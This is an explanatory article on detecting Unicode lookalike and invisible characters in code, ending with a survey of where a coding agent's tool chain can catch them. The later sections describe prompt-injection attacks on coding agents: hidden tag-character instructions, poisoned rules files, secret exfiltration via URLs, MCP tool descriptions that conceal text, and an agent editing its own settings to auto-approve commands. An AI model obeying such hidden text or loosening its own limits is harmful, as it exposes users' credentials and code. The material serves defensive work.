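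NFKC works much better on decorative letters. In the watermark study by Nemecek and colleagues, it merged 96% of the compatibility variants. It missed the other 4% because the study used Python's normalization library, whose data came from Unicode 14, and 158 of the study's 8,275 characters were newer than that.

### Normalization in source code

A compiler must determine whether two spellings of a name refer to the same variable. Leroy and Davis recommend NFC for case-sensitive languages, because programmers in those languages expect two names to be the same only if they look the same. They recommend NFKC for case-insensitive languages, which already treat "E" and "e" as the same letter.

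Python is case-sensitive but normalizes identifiers with NFKC, so names that look different can refer to the same variable. In an example from Leroy and Davis, a function that calculates gravitational acceleration stores the position vector of one body relative to another under a bold italic "𝒓" and the vector's length under a plain "r". A physicist would read these as two different quantities. Python converts both names to "r", so the second value overwrites the first. The function appears to return a vector but returns a single number.

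Any tool that searches Python code for a variable has to normalize names the way Python does, or it will miss some places where the variable appears. Leroy and Davis suggest a warning when a project refers to one variable by names that look different.

Normalization can also change how an existing program behaves. Another of their examples is a C++ program with two counters, both named `lignes_imprimées` (French for "lines printed"). One name encodes "é" as a single code point, and the other encodes it as "e" followed by a combining accent. Without normalization, the program correctly counts the lines in each document and in total. If the compiler starts normalizing names, the inner counter hides the outer one, and the program reports a total of zero and twice the true number for each document.

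Strings are even more vulnerable to normalization, because a program may depend on their exact contents. Leroy and Davis show a C# string that lists special characters with their plain equivalents, such as ① with 1. Running NFKC on that file would turn the ① into 1 and make the list useless. Leroy and Davis say programming languages should not silently normalize strings, and the same advice makes sense for any tool that reads a file and writes it back.

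### Comparing skeletons

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as UTS #39, sets out a method designed for lookalikes. It uses a table in which each confusable character has a prototype, the character or characters that represent everything with that shape. The prototype of the Cyrillic "с" is the Latin "c", and that of "œ" is "o" followed by "e". Software uses the table to turn a name into a skeleton:

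1. Separate accented letters into base letters and accents, a form called NFD.
2. Delete the characters that normally have no visible form of their own, including joiners, tag characters and variation selectors.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype. A character that has none in the table stays as it is.
4. Separate accents again, in case the replacements contain accented letters.

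Two names count as confusable if they have the same skeleton. For `scоpe`, the first two steps change nothing, and the third replaces the Cyrillic "о" with a Latin "o", so the skeleton is "scope". The ordinary Latin name has the same skeleton, so the two names match. A copy of `scope` with an invisible character inside it would also match, because the second step deletes that character.

Two names that contain Hebrew or Arabic letters can look the same on screen even though their characters are stored in a different order. Before comparing such names, the software therefore puts their characters into display order and swaps brackets and similar symbols for their mirror images where the display would do so. Leroy and Davis wrote in January 2024 that Rust's compiler did not do this and would miss some pairs of names that combine Hebrew letters and digits.

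The table also covers lookalikes within one alphabet. It maps the digit 1 to a lowercase "l", so it can match `Circ1e` with `Circle` even though both names are entirely ASCII. This helps catch imitations, but it also makes `x1` and `xl` confusable, even in a font that makes them easy to tell apart. Leroy and Davis suggest that an editor that can identify its font could avoid such warnings by using data for that font.

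Other odd matches arise because the Consortium made the table transitive. If A looks like B and B looks like C, then A and C count as confusable too. The dotted and dotless "i" match because they look the same once an accent replaces the dot. A more precise method could measure how similar two characters are, but the Consortium thought it would require too much computation and data.

### Checking for mixed scripts

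Unlike a skeleton comparison, which requires two names, a mixed-script check works on a single name because it tests whether all the characters can belong to the same writing system.

Unicode lists the scripts in which each character appears. A name is mixed-script if no single script is listed for all its characters. The check flags `scоpe` because four of its letters are Latin and one is Cyrillic.

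Characters that many scripts share, such as digits, count as belonging to all of them. Japanese and Korean normally combine several scripts, so the standard treats each combination as a single writing system. The 2026 version added another for traditional Chinese characters with Latin letters, so a name that combines the two now counts as single-script. Such a name was mixed-script under the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025). Tools that follow different versions can therefore classify the same name differently.

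A project may want to allow some script mixtures and reject others, so the standard defines six restriction levels. Each level allows everything in the levels above it in this table.

| Level | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-only | ASCII characters | `scope` |
| 2. Single script | Characters that share a script | `ѕсоре`, all Cyrillic |
| 3. Highly restrictive | Latin with the usual Chinese, Japanese or Korean combinations | A Japanese name with a Latin abbreviation |
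| 4. Moderately restrictive | Latin with one other widely used script, except Cyrillic or Greek | Latin with Hebrew |
| 5. Minimally restrictive | Any mixture of scripts | `scоpe`, one Cyrillic letter |
| 6. Unrestricted | Characters outside the project's approved set | A name with an unapproved symbol |

Level 4 does not allow Latin to be mixed with Cyrillic or Greek, presumably because so many of their letters look like Latin ones. A project that accepts levels 1 to 4 would reject `scоpe` but accept most other combinations of Latin with one widely used script.

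The standard has a separate check for names that mix digits from different number systems. A Bengali four, for example, looks much like an ordinary 8.

### The same name under all three methods

The Unicode Consortium gives the all-Cyrillic `ѕсоре`, which looks like the Latin `scope`, as an example of an imitation that passes a single-script test. The test looks only for mixed scripts, so it flags a name with one letter replaced but not a name with every letter replaced. Attackers have used this trick to imitate well-known names in web addresses.

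| Name | NFKC | Skeleton | Mixed-script check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `scоpe`, one Cyrillic letter | No change | Matches `scope` | Flagged |
| `ѕсоре`, all Cyrillic | No change | Matches `scope` | Passed |
| `Circ1e`, with the digit 1 | No change | Matches `Circle` | Passed |

`Circ1e` meets even the strictest restriction level, because all its characters are ASCII. A rule that allows only ASCII names would stop both imitations of `scope` but not `Circ1e`.

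The mixed-script check also passes a version of "Circle" whose last five letters come from Unicode's mathematical alphabets, because Unicode doesn't assign those letters to any one script. NFKC normalization turns that version into the ordinary word.

Leroy and Davis show that the standard C functions `isspace` and `exp` have all-Cyrillic lookalikes. An attacker can't imitate every name this way, because some Latin letters have no convincing Cyrillic counterpart.

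Software can check whether a name could be an imitation without having the original, by looking for any string in another script that would have the same skeleton. The Consortium warns that this flags many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words because the two alphabets have so many letters in common. Context can help identify the suspicious ones. A Cyrillic lookalike of "circle" may be appropriate in a Russian web address but suspicious in one that ends in ".com". Similarly, an all-Cyrillic name deserves more attention in a project whose other names are all English.

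### Adapting the checks to code

After the Trojan Source disclosure, the Unicode Consortium formed a Source Code Working Group. The group's final product was UTS #55, source code guidance edited by Leroy and Davis (Unicode Consortium, 2023). This guidance is necessary because checks designed for short identifiers such as domain names work badly on programs.

A Russian programmer might name a class `HTTPЗапрос` ("HTTP request"). An ordinary mixed-script check would flag it, even though the change of alphabet is easy to see and serves a purpose. Leroy and Davis recommend first splitting names at the capitals and punctuation that programmers use to separate words. This gives "HTTP" and "Запрос", each in a single script, so neither needs a warning.

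The same method catches the earlier mistyping of `HTTPОтвет` ("HTTP response"), in which the second part had a Latin "O" and four Cyrillic letters.

A mixed part gets a warning only if its mixture goes beyond what the "highly restrictive" level allows and it looks like a string written in just one of its scripts. The Russian word with the Latin "O" meets both conditions because it looks all-Cyrillic, and `scоpe` meets them because it looks all-Latin. The name `Δt`, a common way of writing a change in time, meets only the first condition. No Greek letter looks like the "t" and no Latin letter looks like the "Δ", so a reader can see that the name is mixed.

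Splitting names into parts does nothing about all-Cyrillic imitations, so Leroy and Davis also recommend comparing skeletons. The result depends on which names the software compares:

| Names compared | What the check can find | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Names in the same file | Two lookalike variables in one function | Misses names in other files |
| Names in all the project's files | A lookalike function defined elsewhere in the project | Flags names that never meet |
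| Names that the code can refer to at that point | A lookalike of a function from an outside library | Requires the compiler's knowledge of the program |

Comparing names within one file would catch the Cyrillic "і" in the earlier C function. It would also catch two functions whose names both look like `sayHello`, if both are in that file. Rust's compiler compares names across a whole package.

The second option can find an imitation of a function from an outside library only if the real function's name appears somewhere in the project, so that the software has something to match. Leroy and Davis think this limit rarely matters, because a project that uses a library function will normally mention its name. An attacker could still imitate a function that the project has never used.

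Leroy and Davis also recommend warning about names that contain characters outside an approved set, which the standard calls the General Security Profile. The set leaves out rare, obsolete and specialized letters, including a rare one that looks exactly like an exclamation mark. This check matters because the Consortium hasn't thoroughly studied lookalikes for characters outside the set.

Comments need a different test. A comment may contain characters that resemble its closing mark, so that a reviewer thinks it ends earlier than it does. The software can look for the skeleton of that mark inside the comment. Ordinary comments rarely contain lookalikes of `*/`, so this should cause few false alarms. Leroy and Davis advise against the same test for strings, which often contain curly quotation marks that resemble the straight ones around them.

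### How complete is the table?

Nemecek and colleagues counted 2,245 groups of characters with a common skeleton in their data from Unicode 17, including 36,066 pairs from different scripts. They excluded another 1,207 characters that resembled only a sequence of characters, as "œ" resembles "oe". The developer paultendo counted characters rather than groups or pairs, and so gives the size of the confusables table as 6,565 in *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*.

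Both counts are already out of date, because the Unicode Consortium (2026) announced "significant revisions" to the table for Unicode 18. ICU, a library many companies use to handle international text, adopted Unicode 18 on 27 October (Unicode Consortium, 2026). Skeletons from different versions may not match, so a tool that stores them has to recompute them after an update.

The table and NFKC overlap, but they disagree in several ways:

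- The table matches the Latin and Cyrillic "o", and NFKC keeps them apart.
- The table turns the digit 1 into "l", and NFKC leaves it as a digit.
- The table turns "œ" into "oe", and NFKC doesn't.
- NFKC converts some special forms of letters and spaces that are not in the table.

In their study of watermarks, Nemecek and colleagues calculated how much hidden information someone could store in ordinary text by swapping characters for similar ones, and how much of that capacity survived each kind of processing. The results give a rough idea of how much variety each method leaves.

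| Language | NFC | NFKC | Removing mixed-script substitutions | Converting to skeletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 59% | 94% | 47% |
| Russian | 100% | 77% | 84% | 42% |
| Greek | 100% | 68% | 88% | 16% |

*Share of the substitution capacity that survived.*

The mixed-script method did little in English because much of the capacity came from full-width and mathematical letters, which don't count as another script. Skeletons left almost half of the capacity because the table doesn't include all of those forms. When the researchers combined full skeletons with NFKC and converted every kind of space to a standard one, they could no longer detect the watermark in any of the 40 language varieties they tested.

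These percentages don't show what share of attacks each method would catch, because they measure information rather than numbers of characters, and some of the substitutes are easy for a reader to see. An attacker may also need to alter only one character, far fewer than a watermark requires.

When Nemecek and colleagues allowed only the substitutes that Unicode approves for use in names, English kept 1.42 of its 4.78 bits of capacity per character. When they instead removed the substitutes from other scripts, it kept 4.50 bits. For English names in code, limiting the permitted characters therefore removes much more variety than banning mixed scripts.

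Nemecek and colleagues describe the table as sparse for Indic scripts and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and the Unicode Consortium acknowledges that the scripts of South and Southeast Asia need special attention. For example, the Tamil word "shri" can begin with either of two letters that normally look different, but on some common devices the two spellings look identical. The table can't represent this because it matches single characters with other characters or sequences, not one sequence with another.

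### False alarms

The simplest check highlights every character that resembles an ASCII one. Leroy and Davis call this "ill-advised" because it has "unacceptable false positive rates" for non-Latin scripts. That is their expert judgement rather than a measurement, but Russian text supports it. The Russian letters "а", "е", "о", "р" and "с" all look like Latin ones, so the check would mark several letters in an ordinary Russian sentence.

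A badly designed check gives constant false alarms to programmers who switch between alphabets, and they will turn it off. Leroy and Davis point out that these programmers are also the most likely to type a letter from the wrong alphabet by accident, so they need the check most.

Comments also cause false warnings. A Russian comment that mentions a function with an English name contains two scripts, so a check on the whole comment will flag it. Checking each word separately avoids most of these warnings, but not all, because people also combine scripts within words, for instance by adding a Russian ending to an English name.

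Leroy and Davis recommend that general-purpose languages allow certain mathematical symbols in names because they make formulas easier to read. But those symbols are outside the General Security Profile, so the recommended warning would flag them. Leroy and Davis accept that people doing scientific computing may need to turn some checks off, and they want projects to be able to turn off the profile warning while still comparing skeletons.

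A check that follows the standard can still mishandle joiner characters. The Persian word for "update" contains a zero-width non-joiner. Without it, the letters connect differently and spell the name Behrooz. The two words look different, but the skeleton computation deletes the non-joiner and gives them the same skeleton. A Persian programmer who used both as identifiers would get a false warning.

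Deleting joiners from the file would be worse, because it would change one word into the other. The Unicode Consortium also notes that the Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is wrong without its non-joiner, and that the Sinhala name for Sri Lanka looks unacceptable without its joiner.

Since Unicode 15, the General Security Profile has excluded both joiners by default. For source code, Leroy and Davis recommend allowing them where they affect how a word looks. Software would then accept the Persian word for "update" but warn about a non-joiner in the middle of `Version`, where it has no visible effect. These rules help less with Tamil, which needs a joiner in only one case. Most of the other Tamil sequences that the rules allow look the same with or without the joiner.

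Emoji rarely appear in names, but they are common in strings and comments. Di Cristofaro shows that the emoji of two women kissing consists of eight code points, including three joiners and one variation selector. A check that counts every invisible character would report four suspicious characters in this one harmless emoji.

English-speaking programmers get some false alarms too, such as the warning about `x1` and `xl`, but they can avoid most others by using only ASCII. A Persian or Sinhala speaker can't do that and still write names in their own language. A project can reasonably require ASCII names if all its contributors work in English, but if coding tools required them in general, nearly all the burden would fall on programmers who don't work in English.

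### Why a warning is safer than a rewrite

A tool should not silently replace code with its skeleton, because the conversion also changes legitimate characters. In the statement `scope = 1`, it would replace the digit with the letter "l", and the program would fail or use the wrong value. The Unicode Consortium says that nobody should use skeletons to normalize names or display skeletons to users.

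A more careful tool might convert only Cyrillic lookalikes in names, but this can still do harm. Suppose a Python file defines two functions that both look like `sayHello`, the real one and an imitation with a Cyrillic letter. The conversion removes the Cyrillic letter, which was evidence of the attack, and gives both functions the same name. Python then uses whichever definition comes last. If that is the attacker's function, every ordinary call to `sayHello` runs the attacker's code.

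A tool can compute skeletons in memory without changing the file. If two different names have the same skeleton, it can show both, with the code point of each character that differs. The programmer can then see that the third character of `scоpe` is U+043E and decide whether it belongs there. A coding agent needs the same information before it copies the name.

Someone still has to decide whether a warning indicates an attack, because a Russian programmer who forgot to switch keyboards would produce the same file and the same warning as an attacker who chose the letter deliberately. The checks also pass any harmful function that has an ordinary name. The Consortium treats its data as one factor among several in deciding whether to alert a user. For registering new names, it suggests a "soft no", which a person can appeal by giving more information. A software project could similarly ask the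 contributor to explain an unusual name before anyone approves the change.

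## Where should a coding agent's tools check for these characters?

Tools can check a file at several points between the repository and the agent's action. No single check is enough. For example, an editor's check misses files that the agent reads without opening an editor, and a compiler's check misses text that is never compiled, such as a bug report.

| Place | What a check can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
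|---|---|---|---|
| Code host | Hidden text in files that people view on the website | Text that an agent downloads directly | Warnings about harmless text |
| Editor | Invisible characters and many lookalikes | Files that nobody opens | False alarms, mostly in text that isn't English |
| Build | Banned characters and confusable names | Instructions that the agent reads before the build | Lists of exceptions |
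| Filter before the model | Tag characters and others on its list | Harmful instructions in visible text | Damage to legitimate text |
| Model | Some harmful instructions, visible or hidden | Different attacks in each model and version | Refusals of harmless work |
| Approval screen | Tools and commands the user doesn't want | Anything the screen doesn't show | The user's time and attention |
| Sandbox | Forbidden actions, whatever caused them | Harmful changes that the agent has permission to make | Less freedom for the agent |

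### The code host

Since 1 May 2025, GitHub has shown a warning when a file on its website contains hidden Unicode text. Its 2021 warning covered only directional controls. The newer notice links to Pillar Security's research on rules files and repeats the advice to open a flagged file in an editor that reveals hidden characters.

The warning helps a person looking at the website, but an agent usually downloads the file and never receives the warning. The warning also doesn't cover lookalike letters, because they aren't hidden.

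*Detecting malicious Unicode* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. James Fuller, a contributor, proposed a large cleanup of some scripts in which he had replaced one ASCII letter in a web address with a Unicode lookalike. No reviewer or automatic check noticed, and the team learned of the change only when Fuller revealed it in a presentation.

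Stenberg, who maintains curl, reproduced the problem with an Armenian letter that looks like a Latin "g". GitHub's comparison page marked the line as changed, but the old and new versions looked identical. An attacker could make the same swap alongside a real fix, which would give the reviewer an innocent explanation for the changed line. Gitea, another code host, displayed a warning that the line contained ambiguous characters. Stenberg wanted more detail but thought the warning was clear enough to prompt an investigation.

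When Stenberg first raised the problem, GitHub employees barely responded. On the day the post appeared, GitHub told him it was treating the problem as a security issue and working on a fix. In *Detecting malicious unicode in merge requests (OD-2434)*, daniel-developer asked OneDev, a smaller code host, for a warning like Gitea's, and OneDev's developers then changed their software.

A compiler's check for confusable variable and function names would not examine a web address in a script. If an attacker had registered the altered address, an agent that ran the script could have contacted the attacker's server. One reader of Stenberg's post objected that domain registries prevent such registrations, but others replied that only some do.

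### The editor

GitHub's advice to open a suspicious file in an editor works only if the editor highlights the characters in that type of file. Visual Studio Code began highlighting uncommon invisible characters and characters that resemble ASCII ones in version 1.63 (*November 2021 (version 1.63)*, 2021). According to the release notes, this highlighting can't detect every deception, partly because the results depend on the user's font and language settings.

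By default, the new highlighting did not apply to Markdown, which developers often use to write rules files and skills. Where that default still applies, a developer could follow GitHub's advice, open a poisoned rules file and see nothing unusual.

Visual Studio Code also has a Restricted Mode for folders the user hasn't marked as trusted. In 2021 its developers recommended it for reviewing code because it highlighted every non-ASCII character. GitHub (2026) announced that users could now browse a new folder safely before deciding whether to trust it.

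Highlighting this many characters all the time would annoy many users. Visual Studio Code's *January 2022 (version 1.64)* (2022) already reduced highlighting for characters in languages the editor supports, but complaints continued in more specialized work. In *Why some characters are marked out?*, a forum thread for the editor Cursor, someone working on a game's translation file got advice to turn off lookalike highlighting. Halonen (2024), in *VSCode unicode characters highlight box*, gave the same advice to users of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, because the editor put orange boxes around common mathematical symbols.

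Turning off the feature also removes its protection against real attacks. Visual Studio Code lets users exempt individual characters, which is safer when only a few symbols cause problems.

Revealing invisible characters can make text misleading. Leroy and Davis give the example of a string in Arabic and English that means "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google". If an editor replaces the invisible directional characters with ordinary symbols, the words change order and seem to mean that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube. They therefore recommend small marks that preserve each character's normal effect.

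Accounts differ on how well editors reveal variation selectors, the characters that hide GlassWorm's program. Leroy and Davis wrote in January 2024 that Visual Studio Code outlines a character that has a variation selector attached, but Endor Labs found that GlassWorm's hidden program looked blank in the editor. Both could be right, because Unicode treats a run of variation selectors as part of the character before it, so thousands of them might produce only one small outline. An editor could make such a run much more obvious by showing how many characters are hidden.

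An editor can also show a line ending where the compiler doesn't recognise one. In another example from Leroy and Davis, a C program appears to have a comment on one line and a safety check on the next, but the two are separated only by a rare Unicode line separator. The compiler doesn't treat that character as a line ending, so it skips the safety check as part of the comment. Colouring the comments wouldn't help, because the editor uses its own rule for line endings to decide what to colour.

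### The build

Many projects run automatic checks on every proposed change, a practice called continuous integration (CI). After Fuller's test, curl added a CI job that examines every file in the project. The job fails if it finds a non-ASCII character, unless the character is on a short list of allowed ones or the file is exempt. The team also replaced non-ASCII characters in its test files with escape sequences, or with plain ASCII where someone had used them by mistake.

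This rule would have caught Fuller's letter without a table of lookalikes, and it also catches invisible characters. It misses imitations that use only ASCII, such as the digit 1 in place of the letter l. It suits curl because most of its files are already ASCII. A project with messages in many languages would need far more exceptions, and an attacker could put a lookalike in any exempt file.

Projects can also use an existing scanner, such as anti-trojan-source, an open-source tool that Snyk's *Defending Against Glassworm* recommends. It searches for 277 listed characters and for everything Unicode classifies as a format or control character, apart from tabs and line endings. Searching by category covers tag characters and any format characters that Unicode adds later. The tool gives the line, column and code point of each match.

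Snyk, which sells security software, calls the 277 characters "confusable", but 256 of them are variation selectors. The others it names are directional controls, invisible characters and a special space. None of these is a lookalike letter, so the scanner would probably have missed the one in curl's web address. It would also flag legitimate characters, including the joiners in Persian words and the variation selectors in ordinary emoji.

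Snyk's sample CI job scans eight types of source file, but not Markdown. A project that copied the job unchanged would leave its Markdown rules files and skills unchecked.

Compilers can also check names, and some have rejected or warned about directional controls since the Trojan Source disclosure. Leroy and Davis recommend checking for lookalike names in the editor or, at the latest, during compilation. If the check runs only after a successful build, a programmer who typed a letter from the wrong alphabet may get a mysterious compiler error first.

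They also recommend a tool that removes unnecessary directional characters from code and inserts the ones needed to display it correctly. A project that requires this conversion can make its code look right even in a review tool that treats it as ordinary text.

A check at build time often comes too late for a coding agent. The agent usually reads files before it builds the project, so a hidden instruction may already have reached the model. Developers can scan all of a project's text files before the agent starts, but the agent may later read bug reports, web pages and newly installed packages that the scan didn't cover.

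### Removing characters before the model

The software that passes text to a model can check all these sources if developers apply a filter to every one. The simplest filter deletes tag characters, as Sourcegraph apparently did for Amp. This removes any instruction written in them, however persuasive its wording.

A filter can delete tag characters with little harm to ordinary text, because it can recognize and keep the few flag emoji that use them.

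Zero-width characters need more care because Persian spelling and many emoji depend on them. A filter could keep single joiners where the script needs them and flag long runs of joiners or any that appear inside English words.

Replacing characters can be as harmful as deleting them. The SANS Internet Storm Center warns that when software substitutes similar characters for ones it can't represent, it may turn a harmless full-width accent into a single quotation mark. In code, a quotation mark can end a string and change the meaning of the code after it. Any security check should therefore run after these changes, on the text that the model or program will receive.

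Cleaning also causes trouble when an agent edits the file. If the agent rewrites the whole file from the cleaned text, it deletes characters the user never asked it to change. A Persian message could change meaning, or a test file for a security scanner could lose the invisible characters it needs. If the agent instead tries to replace one passage, its cleaned copy may not match the original, and the edit will fail. That failure is less dangerous because it doesn't change the file unnoticed.

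A better design would leave the file alone and replace the hidden characters in the model's copy with a visible note, such as "40 tag characters removed here". The editing tool would then change only the requested passage and preserve every other byte of the file. The note should give the number and type of hidden characters but not their values, because a model with a code tool could decode the message from them.

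### The Broken-Token method

Broken-Token, a filter by Zychlinski and Kainan, divides the number of characters in a text by the number of tokens. Encoded text usually breaks into more, shorter tokens, so a low ratio is suspicious. The filter doesn't need a list of suspicious characters.

In the earlier example, shifting each letter of a passage three places in the alphabet lowered the average from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1. The threshold for GPT-4o's tokenizer was 2.92, so the filter would flag only the shifted version.

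Zychlinski and Kainan tested almost 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each: the shifted alphabet, reversed text, letters replaced with similar digits, binary, and Base64. They found the best threshold for each of four tokenizers, between 2.69 and 2.92, and overall accuracy ranged from 99.7% to 99.9%. They apparently chose the thresholds and measured accuracy on the same prompts, so the method may do slightly worse on new text.

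The method adds almost no computation, because software has to tokenize the text anyway. It worked on texts as short as about three tokens. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest checking a few tokens at a time to find an encoded passage inside ordinary text, but they give only an example and no error rate.

They did not measure how the method handles source code, invisible characters or lookalike letters from other alphabets. Code would probably cause many false alarms, since brackets, operators and abbreviated names often produce short tokens. Checking only five tokens at a time could cause even more, because a function may normally end with five tokens of punctuation. A single Cyrillic letter would hardly change the average for a whole file. A long message in tag characters should stand out, but searching for those characters directly would be simpler and more reliable.

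Accuracy dropped sharply for Chinese and Arabic. To distinguish these languages from encoded English, Zychlinski and Kainan add a second tokenizer, from GPT-2, which often splits a non-Latin character into several tokens. Their software turns each token back into text separately and adds up the lengths. The total equals the length of the original text for ordinary English but is greater for Chinese, because each fragment of a character counts as at least one character.

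This remedy could miss hidden messages written in tag characters. Those characters also break into fragments, so English text containing them might be mistaken for a non-Latin language. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test encoded messages in non-Latin scripts.

The method may be useful for screening English prompts in a chatbot. In a coding agent, it should at most flag files for a closer look, and it shouldn't block them automatically unless it has been tested on real code.

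### Fixed filters and trained refusal

Companies can also train models to refuse instructions from untrusted text. Claude Code was refusing invisible instructions in a skill by February 2026. Four of five newer models followed none of the real GitHub attacks that Nakibly and Babo replayed. Johann Rehberger reports in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* that an attack with invisible instructions worked several times, but the method was often very unreliable. Models frequently refused, and some weren't vulnerable.

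Training a model to refuse harmful instructions can protect against those in HTML comments or plain English, which a character filter would let through. But whether the model refuses may depend on the model, the product or the wording of the attack. A filter for tag characters gives the same result every time, and a developer can test it on all 128 code points in the block.

The better choice depends on how often the characters have a legitimate use. Tag characters are so rare outside flags that a fixed filter should remove or block them before the model receives them. The filter should also report what it found, because silent removal would hide evidence of an attack. A Cyrillic letter or a joiner may be normal, so deciding whether it belongs takes some knowledge of the project. A model could help with that decision if its software gave it the code points, but it might still overlook the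 problem.

### The approval screen

Many agents ask for the user's approval before they use a new tool or run a command. Rashidi (2026) found in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* that the text on an approval screen can differ from the text the model receives.

The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Each tool has a description, which the model receives on every turn and the user may see once, before approving the tool. Rashidi proposes a "byte-faithful" display, which accounts for everything in the text sent to the model. If the font can't draw a character, the display should show a placeholder, as a web browser shows an empty box for a missing glyph. Alternatively, the software could refuse to display the description until someone has normalized it.

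A placeholder shows the user that a hidden character is present but not what it means, which is enough for a cautious user to reject the tool. It doesn't expose lookalikes, because a font can draw an Armenian or Cyrillic letter. For a command that downloads a file, the screen could also show the code point of every non-ASCII character in the web address.

Rashidi also wants the software to ask the user for approval again if a tool's description changes. The software would store a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the approved description, and compare it with the hash of any later version. Package managers already use hashes in a similar way to check that a package's contents haven't changed. The protocol lets a tool provider announce that its list of tools has changed, but doesn't require the user to approve the new descriptions.

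The study used a test client with a simplified approval screen and did not measure whether models obeyed the text they received. Rashidi knew of no widely used client with a byte-faithful display. Even a good display helps only if users read it, and people who have to approve dozens of harmless commands may stop reading them.

### Permissions and sandboxes

Permissions limit what an agent can do, so they can work even when every character check fails. A sandbox enforces these limits by running the agent's commands in an environment that can access only certain files, programs and websites.

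The attack on Amp, which sent out a secret in a web address, fails if the agent can't read the secret or if the sandbox blocks the address. These limits work whether the instruction is in tag characters, an HTML comment or plain English, and they also apply to malicious code in a test file.

Coding agents need these limits more than most chatbots do. Rashidi notes that they often have access to unpublished code, cloud credentials, developers' Git keys, and any passwords or tokens pasted earlier in the conversation. A developer can reduce the possible damage by giving the agent a separate account and a temporary token that works for only one project.

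The agent must not be able to change its own limits. Rehberger's attack on GitHub Copilot exploited the agent's ability to edit its settings and turn on automatic approval of commands. He found other files that could have the same result, including one that defines tasks for the editor to run. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes further flaws, since fixed, that could have leaked access tokens or run code without the user's confirmation.

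Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) added a confirmation step for edits to sensitive files. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that developers could attach their own code to an agent to block commands before they run. It also advised users who turned on automatic approval to sandbox terminal commands. This is sensible because automatic approval removes the person who might have stopped a harmful command.

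Another change addresses malicious updates like those in GlassWorm. According to GitHub, Visual Studio Code now waits two hours before automatically installing a new version of an extension. The delay gives researchers and registries a little time to find malware, though two hours may not be enough if it is well hidden.

Strict limits make an agent less useful. An agent without internet access can't install a missing package, for example, so developers usually have to allow some addresses. An attacker may be able to use one of those addresses to receive stolen data.

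A sandbox also can't stop harmful changes to files that the agent has permission to edit. In Pillar Security's demonstration, the agent's task was to create a web page, and it added the attacker's script to that page. The script would run later in visitors' browsers, outside the sandbox. An agent could similarly copy a lookalike web address into a project. Projects therefore need to check an agent's changes before accepting them, and a CI job like curl's can do this for pull requests from both agents and people.
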